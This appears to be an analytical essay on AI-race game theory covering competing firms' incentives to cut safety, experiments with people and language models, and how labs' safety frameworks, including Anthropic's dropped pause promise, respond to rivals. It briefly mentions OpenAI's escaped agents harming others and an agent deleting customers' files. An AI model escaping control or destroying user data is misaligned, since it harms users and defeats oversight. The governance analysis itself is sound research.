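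However, the cancellation works only if the risk is the same whoever wins. If a firm's own haste adds to the risk, the size of the catastrophe matters again and gives the firm a reason to slow down. A firm that believes it is more careful than its rivals has an even stronger reason to race, because it expects a higher chance of catastrophe if a rival wins. Several firms can believe this at once, though they cannot all be right.

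More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the chance of doom once AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. Extra resources make doom less likely below the critical number of firms and more likely above it. Below that number, firms can invest in both speed and safety. A limit on chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

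Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that if one firm commits to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, provided the commitment is credible. A cautious public AI project could have a similar effect. How firms could monitor each other and stop together is a subject for richer models.

### Whether two rivals are safer than five

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. He assumed that every player ends up with a product and that the least careful player determines the risk for all. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make its product stronger and so more likely to win, but past some unknown threshold the technology causes a catastrophe.

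A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival gives up strength without making anyone safer, because the rival sets the level of risk. All players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level determined by the one that cares most about winning. If a small advantage is decisive enough, all players drop their restrictions altogether, even if they all value winning far less than they fear catastrophe.

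The benefit of loosening restrictions a little is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. The fraction falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small improvement is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players. As long as the players value the prize less than they fear the catastrophe, two rivals are the worst case. A single developer is safer than two or ten.

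Today's AI industry partly resembles both models. Several companies sell competing products, as in Polborn's model, and OpenAI's escaped agents showed that a company's mistakes can harm others before it wins anything. But if the first company to automate AI research gains a large advantage, the race is closer to the one Armstrong and colleagues described. In Polborn's model, a newcomer that cares more about winning than anyone else can make all the others more reckless, although having more competitors otherwise makes developers more cautious. Moving from one developer to two is dangerous in both models, but we can't tell from them whether adding a fifth makes things worse.

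### Experiments with people

Equilibrium models assume that players calculate well. To see what people actually do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and had them play the heads of two competing companies. In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more at once:

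| Own choice | Payoff if the rival chooses Safe | Payoff if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, and averaged nine rounds. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 if the two had tied. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a company that chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 20% chance of a setback.

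The data from 338 participants supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about as often under the 90% maximum as under the 60% one. Their appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The game's payoffs may explain part of the first result. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once and the other doesn't respond, the first wins outright. Even under the 90% maximum, the risk of a setback is only 10%, so the first player's expected payoff is about 99 units.

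The paper's title comes from analyses the researchers chose after seeing their hypotheses fail. The clearest finding was that people copied their rivals. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. Among pairs who had both just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

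The design also gives players who are behind an unusually good reason to gamble. Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, so one that expects to lose can choose Unsafe without expecting one. A real AI company that is behind can still cause an accident that hurts people outside the race. The experiment left out such harm, along with customers, regulators and reputations. It supports the models' prediction that carelessness spreads from one rival to another, but it cannot show how strong that effect is among company boards with billions of dollars at stake.

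### Experiments with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same two-player game. They compared 60 playthroughs by each model with 340 by people from the earlier experiment. The table shows the average share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
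| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Individual people varied far more than copies of any one model. The researchers identified common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the people. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half of its games fit none of these patterns, so players with similar averages can behave quite differently.

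The researchers also ran 180 races with three to five players, using two of the OpenAI models. In each round the companies divided a benefit of 4 units in proportion to their speed, and those that chose Safe lost 1 unit. Adding players did not consistently make the models choose Unsafe more often. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

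The models probably did not always understand the game. In a separate check, an older and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's choices under one assignment of the letters but not the other. The larger models may well follow the game better, but these results are a poor guide to how companies behave. They are more useful as a warning about simulating an AI race with language models instead of studying real races.

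### One prize, one finish line

In all these models, the race ends and someone wins. Three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI might instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no finish line. Companies would still be tempted to hurry, especially when the gaps between them were small. But no single step would win everything, and a company that lost one round could win the next. In terms of the first model, enmity would be lower and the leader could take more safety precautions.

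Catching up has been possible so far, as Google's recovery in 2026 showed, which supports the model of a perpetual race with no finish line. But a company's behaviour depends on which race it believes it is in. If its leaders expect automated AI research to decide the contest permanently, they will act as if there were a finish line, whether or not one exists.

Being first is not always an advantage. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the regulations are clear. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes both kinds of advantage in a model of when firms deploy AI. An advantage for the first firm can make firms deploy too early, and the risk of this rises as their technologies become more similar.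 But a firm may also wait too long, hoping that a rival will take the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe. The frontier companies show little sign of waiting at present, since their releases are so close together.

Rivalry is only one reason developers hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into a preference for earlier rewards, the fact that others bear part of the danger, and the contest itself. A developer without rivals would still want its rewards early, so ending the contest would not remove all the pressure to hurry.

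### Whether safety has to cost speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. A real company can sometimes give up something other than speed. An AI developer uses its chips for capability research, safety research and serving customers, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examined what happens if the extra chips for safety come from the customers' share. Customers get slower or more limited service for a while, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before.

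In Gan's baseline case, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. Rules that also took chips away from capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. The exact figures depend on guesses about how much safety research achieves, which nobody can yet measure. Gan also considers a single lab with close rivals. If it gives its customers worse service, some of them will leave, and it will have less money to spend on chips. It would then still lose speed, but later.

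Safety can also be profitable. Askell and colleagues note that companies in most industries make their products safe because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. If business customers refuse to use an AI agent that deletes their files, its developer will fix the problem. They think these incentives are weaker in AI than in other industries. Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and they have no reason to pay extra to prevent harm to strangers. Competition is therefore likely to make models reliable in ways customers notice, but to do much less to prevent rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

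### Making cooperation pay

Askell and colleagues treated responsible development as a collective action problem, in which companies would all gain from being careful but each is tempted not to be. They did not conclude that a race to the bottom was inevitable, and they named five conditions that make such problems easier to solve: companies trust each other, gain a lot if all are careful, lose little if they are careful alone, gain little by being careless alone, and lose a lot if all are careless.

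A small example shows how the conditions work together. The numbers are one company's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company is careless | 4 | 1 |

With these payoffs, being careless pays one unit more whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival does not help. Now suppose that a company that is careless alone gets 2 instead of 4, because a regulator fines it or its customers leave. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful pays 3*p* and being careless pays 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Being careful is then better if *p* is above one half. If being careful alone also pays 0.5 instead of 0, a chance above one third is enough. Companies therefore do not need complete trust in one another if something else has already reduced the reward for being careless alone.

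The authors proposed four ways to bring these conditions about: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research and engineering problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. Correcting misconceptions matters because a company that wrongly believes its rivals are reckless, or that second place is worthless, will cut back on safety needlessly.

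Money could also make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Before the race is decided, all companies promise that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If the companies pledge 80% of the prize to causes they all value three-quarters as much as keeping the money, the effective enmity falls to 0.25. The leader can then choose complete safety. Both companies gain from signing, because the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the loser's from 0 to 0.6.

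The pledge works only if the companies expect the winner to keep it. Bova and colleagues suggest that it should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company gives up anything alone. Ensuring that the winner pays is harder, since a company that had made such profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

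## When rivals can stop: trust, visibility and timing

Fines and profit-sharing pledges change what a company gains by hurrying. But some companies may already prefer to stop if their rivals do too, and lack only the confidence that the rivals will. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why such an agreement is so hard to reach. The answer depends partly on what each company would do if its rivals did stop.

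### A dilemma or a coordination problem

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries, but the same model fits two companies. Each company chooses a careful or a hurried pace, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. Their chances are equal if they choose the same pace; otherwise, the hurried company is more likely to win. If either hurries, both face the extra danger.

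Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, that a careful company beats a hurried one a quarter of the time, and that the danger lowers each company's payoff by 1. The table shows one company's expected payoffs.

| Danger costs 1 | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 3 |
| Company hurries | 7 | 5 |

Hurrying pays more whatever the rival does, so both hurry and get 5, though they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger costs 3 instead, the payoffs change:

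| Danger costs 3 | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 1 |
| Company hurries | 5 | 3 |

Now a company does best by doing whatever its rival does. This is a coordination problem, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, with one equilibrium where both companies are careful and another where both hurry. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from hurrying alone, which is 2 in both tables, exceeds the loss from the danger.

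In the dilemma, trust does not help, so the payoffs have to change, for example through a fine of more than 2 for hurrying. In the coordination problem, a company will be careful without any fine if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. Inspections could provide that confidence, as could a credible promise to be careful as long as the other side is. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) suggests such a promise for rival states.

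When a rival can stop, the size of the catastrophe affects a company's decision, although it cancelled out in the models where somebody was going to build the technology anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, calculates how likely doom has to be for a company to stop when its rival stops. If winning is a gain of *W*, doom is a loss of *D* and nobody gains or loses anything if both stop, then a company is better off building alone only while the chance of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because a rival that has stopped cannot win.

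Companies sometimes have no common interest in stopping. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, two players who always chose Safe earned more on average than two who always chose Unsafe only if the maximum risk of a setback was above about 13%. Players facing the 10% maximum therefore had a joint interest in choosing Unsafe, and trusting each other more would not have changed that.

The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei suggest that their companies are not in that position, but they do not show which of the other two games the companies are playing. In both, companies would rather all stop than all race. The games differ in whether a company would keep its word once the others had stopped, and no frontier developer has yet had to make that choice.

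Companies also choose more than once, so one that hurries now can expect its rival to hurry later. This threat can make care worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, but it weakens as AGI approaches because the rival may have no later chance to retaliate. Suppose that in the first table each round without AGI also gives each company 2 if both are careful and 1 if both hurry, while a company that hurries alone gets 3. By Abraham and colleagues' formula, the threat then works only if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below one half.

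### Stopping in full view

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, depends on the more advanced firm. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

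A firm keeps developing more capable AI as long as the proportional gain in profit exceeds the hazard rate. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 3%, the work is worthwhile at a hazard of 2% a month but not at 4%. Rivalry makes firms continue longer because part of the gain comes from taking business from the other firm.

If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, then in every equilibrium both stop by the point where a firm would stop even if its rival already had. A firm that stops there knows the other will see it and stop too, so it loses nothing by stopping first. In some equilibria, one firm stops earlier and the other continues alone for a while.

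Even within this limit, close competitors can go further than a firm without serious competition would. With one set of the paper's parameters, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two close competitors could both go on to 3.5. The limit also holds for more than two firms, provided that they all see immediately when any of them stops.

### When news travels slowly

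A firm that stops falls further behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues because the rival is still developing. If firms take long enough to learn of a stop, racing is each firm's best response to a rival that races until it learns of one. Endless racing is then an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

In the paper's main numerical example, the hazard rate is 1 per period, so a race lasts one period on average before disaster. Measured in multiples of a firm's current profit per period, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.74. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if a stop takes more than 15 periods on average to become known. Because stopping together is worth so much more than racing, firms in this example that trust each other to be rational can avoid endless racing even if news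 of a stop spreads very slowly.

If each firm learns sooner that the other has stopped, both will eventually stop, but each would still prefer to stop second. They may therefore hold out for a while and go past the limit, though they will overshoot it by less if they can detect a stop faster.

### Three levels of trust

Distrust is more damaging than slow news. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational instead. Rational firms can both stop on an agreed date without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope the other follows.

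With low trust, firms can't stop either together on an agreed date or by one going first, and every equilibrium is an endless race. With medium trust, rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, but endless racing is also an equilibrium. Neither firm would go first if its rival were waiting for proof. With high trust, going first is worthwhile, which limits how likely an endless race can be. If the odds that the rival is rational are three times the minimum needed to make going first worthwhile, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most one in nine.

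Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it can undermine an agreement to stop on a certain date, because each firm is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting risks a disaster, but the risk is small if proof arrives quickly, so faster detection makes cheating on the agreement more attractive. If both firms wait for proof, it never comes and neither stops.

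The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example for a firm that gives its rival an 8% chance of being rational.

| Average time to detect a stop | Trust needed to stop on an agreed date | Trust needed to go first | Possible outcomes at 8% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | 7% | 30% | Stopping together or endless racing |
| 1 period | 12% | 11% | Endless racing only |
| 0.4 periods | 21% | 7% | One firm may stop first and the other follow |

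Cutting the delay from four periods to one makes it impossible to stop early, but cutting it further, to 0.4 periods, makes stopping possible in a different way. Even then, at 8% trust, just above the threshold, the paper's bound allows up to about an 80% chance that two rational firms race forever.

These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is so great that even a small chance of stopping together justifies the risk of going first. With an average delay of two periods, lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.6 raises the trust needed to go first from 17% to 38%. Companies therefore need more trust when the danger is moderate than when it is extreme.

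In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes the paper as support for "trust, but verify", as in nuclear arms control. He wants companies to share information about their AI development and outsiders to have tools for checking it. The model supports having both trust and verification, but where trust is weak, a modest improvement in verification could do harm unless companies also had some reason not to wait for one another.

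All these results assume that the danger ends when development does. If the finished technology remains dangerous, a firm gains less by stopping, and whether it stops depends on how fast the hazard is rising. A high but constant hazard would not stop the race, since the firm would face it whether or not it stopped.

### Pacing behind safety research

A permanent stop is also more than most advocates of a slowdown want. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which two firms can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment, and can speed up again after a pause. Safety, which includes alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g*. There is a risk of disaster only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety can handle, but that risk remains even during a pause.

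Suppose, as a worked example, that *g* is 0.4. Each unit of a firm's own capability adds 0.5 to the growth of its profit, each unit of its rival's capability subtracts 0.3, and the discount rate is 0.25 per period. The hazard does not depend on how far capability has moved ahead of safety.

If both firms pace themselves at speed 0.4, their profits grow at 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.08 per period without danger. Pacing is therefore worth 1/(0.25 − 0.08), or 5.88, times current profit. If both race at speed 1, their profits grow at 0.2 per period but they face the hazard *λ*, so racing is worth 1/(0.05 + *λ*) times current profit.

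| Hazard per period | Pacing together | Racing together | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.88 | 10 | Racing only |
| 12% | 5.88 | 5.88 | Both |
| 20% | 5.88 | 4 | Both |
| 35% | 5.88 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*) × (0.5 − 0.3), which is 12%. Racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at most (1 − *g*) × 0.5, which is 30%. Between these values both are equilibria, so if both firms are racing, neither gains by pacing alone, even though both would do better if they both paced.

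To see why, consider what happens at a 20% hazard if each firm chooses one speed for good and never reacts to the other:

| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm always paces | 5.88 | 1.82 |
| Firm always races | 14.29 | 4 |

As in Polborn's model, a firm that slows down while its rival races loses business without making anyone safer, so its payoff falls from 4 to 1.82. Each firm therefore keeps racing if it expects the other to.

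The table is also a prisoner's dilemma, since a firm could earn 14.29 by racing against a rival that never reacted. Visibility turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, because firms that can see each other do react. If both pace until one speeds up, and both race forever after that, the one that speeds up gets 4 instead of 14.29, so it has no reason to speed up.

Above 30%, racing is no longer an equilibrium because a firm with a lead would slow down even if its rival kept racing. The leader alone determines the danger until the rival catches up, and it values that period of safety more than the lead it gives up.

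Firms can also wait too long to slow down. Suppose two firms are level with each other at a 20% hazard but have already raced ahead of safety. They would have to stop growing until safety caught up, and the danger would remain during the pause. If they are more than about 0.64 units ahead of safety, which takes just over one period of racing, the harm from pausing outweighs the benefit and both prefer to keep racing.

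Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with that research gives up less growth. If *g* rose from 0.4 to 0.7, racing would be an equilibrium only up to a hazard of 15%. At a hazard of 20%, the firms would then no longer risk settling into racing, the worse equilibrium.

### Hidden capabilities

A firm can only react to what it sees, and AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag before a rival can see a new capability. During that lag, a firm that has promised to pace itself can race in secret, and it keeps the extra capability after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

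At a 20% hazard, pacing is worth 5.88 and secret racing is worth:

| Lag before the rival finds out | Value of racing in secret |
|---|---|
| No lag | 4.00 |
| 1 period | 4.70 |
| 2 periods | 5.34 |
| 3 periods | 5.95 |

Pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to about 2.9 periods. If a period is a year, hiding a model for a few months would not matter much. But at a hazard of 13%, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the longest tolerable lag is about a third of a period, or four months. At a hazard of 30% or more, pacing can be sustained with any lag.

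The model assumes that a hidden capability earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. Neither assumption is quite true of AI. A company can use an unreleased system to help build the next one, which makes a secret lead worth more, and the system can do harm outside the company, as OpenAI's escaped agents did. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company, could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models.

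Labs could go beyond revealing their findings and share them. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that publish every capability finding immediately slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, because no lab can get ahead and each lab's research speeds up everyone's progress towards danger, including its own. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing also helps foreign competitors.

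### More players and different beliefs

Most of these results are for two firms, and adding firms makes coordination harder. A company that is 90% sure each of four rivals will hold back is only about 66% sure that all four will, if their decisions are independent. Retaliation is also harder to target, because racing to punish one company that cheated ends restraint among those that kept their promises too.

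*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* does include more than two firms. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all, the others slow down only partly and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. The risk levels depend on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Each lab also keeps the same research budget throughout, so the model leaves out the threats and responses that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's work.

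The firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real companies do not. Suppose two companies both consider doom nine times as bad as winning is good, so the threshold for stopping is 10%, but one puts the chance of doom at 5% and the other at 20%. The optimist will build whatever its rival does. The pessimist would stop if the optimist did, but since the optimist won't, the pessimist builds too. One optimist is enough to keep the race going, even if both companies are rational and can see everything the other does. To its rival, the optimist looks like the type that never stops. Better evidence about the danger could therefore help companies coordinate more than better monitoring would.

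The models also treat each firm as a single decision-maker that cares only about profit. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees can make racing more expensive by leaving, and they can tell outsiders about an AI model their employer would rather hide.

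Governments could impose the fines that a prisoner's dilemma requires or the inspections that help with a coordination problem. They could also make a slowdown harder, since competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to one and a government may want its own companies to win. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) saw races develop between companies, between state-backed companies, and between states. Once states are racing, an agreement between two companies in the same country may not hold unless their government believes its foreign rivals will slow down too.

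## What competition has done to releases, testing and safety rules

Game theory predicts that close rivals will cut safety, but it does not show how to recognise this in a real company. A company may weaken a rule because a rival is catching up, because the rule never worked well, or because it no longer expects the government to act. One way to separate these causes is to ask what the company would have done without a close rival. Nobody can test this directly, but companies' stated reasons, the timing of their decisions and the wording of their new rules all provide evidence.

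### What safety frameworks say about rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Developers wrote the first ones voluntarily, and governments in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all make some safeguards depend on what other developers do.

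In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. In 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

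OpenAI could meet the condition about overall risk even when that risk was very high, because a second dangerous system may add little to the danger that the first has already created.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* argued in its February 2025 version that some safeguards do society much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It said Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under this wording, Google DeepMind could decline to adopt the protocols even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

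Anthropic rewrote its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The July version sets out three situations in which competitors' conduct determines what the company must do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Framework | Situation | What the developer may or must do |
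|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its requirements, under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | May not follow all of its own |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
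| Anthropic, July 2026 | All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Must match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

Anthropic's commitments do not cover the situation in which several companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless. That situation is the most likely one, because the top three developers are only months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases it has not listed, but it does not promise to. Even a company that was ahead would struggle to find clear evidence of its lead, because its rivals keep their best models private.

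If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, it can still go ahead on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public. The decision also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors.

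Conditional promises can support restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, each firm holds back because it knows the other will respond if it speeds up. But OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses mainly allow them to be less cautious when others are careless. Anthropic's clauses allow this too, but they also require more caution when others are careful. A single reckless developer could therefore give all three companies a reason to be less cautious.

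### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, set out levels of safeguards, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026.

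Anthropic mainly justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

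Companies seldom admit to loosening a safety rule because of their rivals, so these statements are unusually direct evidence. They are also convenient, since blaming competitors and the government sounds better than saying that a promise had become too burdensome to keep. Anthropic changed the rule because of what it expected its rivals to do. It acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes, in which a careful company pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

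Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the new version that have little to do with rivals. It had found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

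The strictest safeguards may also have been beyond any single company. In a report cited by Anthropic on protecting model weights from theft, the research organisation RAND described its highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. That level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

A company without rivals would have faced the same ambiguous tests and the same hackers, but it could have kept its promise to pause and waited for better tests or security, losing only time. Competition is therefore a good explanation for why Anthropic gave up that promise. It explains much less about why Anthropic stopped listing specific safeguards for future models, an approach the company says had proved too rigid.

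Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. A member of Anthropic's board defended the change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the purpose of a binding commitment is to prevent a company from giving in later, when the temptation is strongest. A promise that lapses when rivals press ahead also gives those rivals little assurance, and in a coordination problem they need assurance before they will slow down themselves.

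Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. He agreed that competition had caused the change but did not think this excused it. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he blamed AI companies for the race because they had spent years stalling regulation. If they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, no competitor could have undercut them. The criticism is fair, but it leaves open what Anthropic should do while no such law exists.

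Competition has also spread safety rules. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies now use similar filters against bioweapons research. Amodei's "race to the top" has therefore had a real success. But publishing a framework and filtering dangerous requests are small sacrifices for a company compared with halting its research, and Anthropic itself has dropped its promise to halt.

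### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold for which it had once planned some of its strictest safeguards.

Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. In the policy's example, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, that gain would happen twice in a year, for a total of about 81-fold.

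The new pace must be twice both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July revision specified that AI does not meet the definition if it merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, so that overall progress stays steady. Rewriting a threshold while approaching it invites suspicion, but Anthropic still reached the threshold under the new wording four months later.

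The company's public position moved quickly that autumn. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from automated research as low and described the models' effect on the company's own research as in line with current trends. (A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a new model.) The later steps came in documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared:

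| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

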